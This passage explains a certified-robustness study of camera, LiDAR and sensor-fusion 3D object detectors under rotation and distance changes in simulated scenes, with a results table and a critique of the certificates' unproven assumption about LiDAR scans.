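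The table shows results for 62 simulated scenes, in percent. "Detected" means that the guaranteed confidence is at least 0.8. "Located" means that the volume shared by the predicted and true boxes is guaranteed to be more than half of the total volume they cover together. Each cell gives values for rotations up to ±10°, ±20° and ±30°.

| Detector | Input | Detected | Located |
|---|---|---|---|
| MonoCon | camera | 75.8 / 75.8 / 75.8 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
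| SECOND | LiDAR | 0 / 0 / 0 | 100 / 100 / 0 |
| CLOCs | both | 88.7 / 50.0 / 50.0 | 100 / 69.4 / 53.2 |
| FocalsConv | both | 100 / 100 / 100 | 0 / 0 / 0 |

The table only partly supports Huang and colleagues' conclusion that combining the sensors makes detectors more robust. CLOCs is the only detector with certificates for both tasks, and at ±30° it is the only one that can guarantee the location. But up to ±20°, the LiDAR-only detector guarantees the location in every scene, compared with 69.4% of scenes for CLOCs and none for FocalsConv. The 62 scenes are also not independent tests, because they come from only 15 places in one simulated town, with the car colours and surroundings changed.

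The location guarantees are often far below the accuracy measured under attack. Huang and colleagues searched for the worst angle in steps of 0.01° and found that the smoothed CLOCs still located the car in 98.4% of scenes at ±30°, although the certified figure was 53.2%. For FocalsConv at ±10°, the measured figure was 100% and the certified figure was 0%. One likely reason is that the certificate combines the worst case for each of the seven numbers that describe a box, and these worst cases may never occur together.

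They also certified the detectors against changes in distance, with the car anywhere between 10 and 15 metres away. CLOCs had a guaranteed detection in 61.3% of scenes and a guaranteed location in 48.4%. The other three detectors had no guaranteed locations over this range.

To compute Mx and Mp, Huang and colleagues assume that within a very small range of angles, no two recordings differ by more than the two at the ends. They could not prove this, and all these certificates depend on it. The assumption held when they compared images from six places in the simulator, but they report no such test for laser scans.

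For scans, a failure is easy to construct. As the car turns, a beam that otherwise lands on a wall may briefly hit the edge of a mirror in front of it. If this happens between two grid angles, the scans at both angles show the wall, and only scans in between contain a point on the mirror. With coordinates in metres, a 1-metre jump is four times σp and would lower q to about 0.003%. A vote with 1,000 noisy copies is too small to give a useful limit for such a low percentile. Finer steps make missed jumps less likely but cannot rule them out, so a strict guarantee would have to use the geometry of the scene to find every angle at which a beam jumps from one surface to another.
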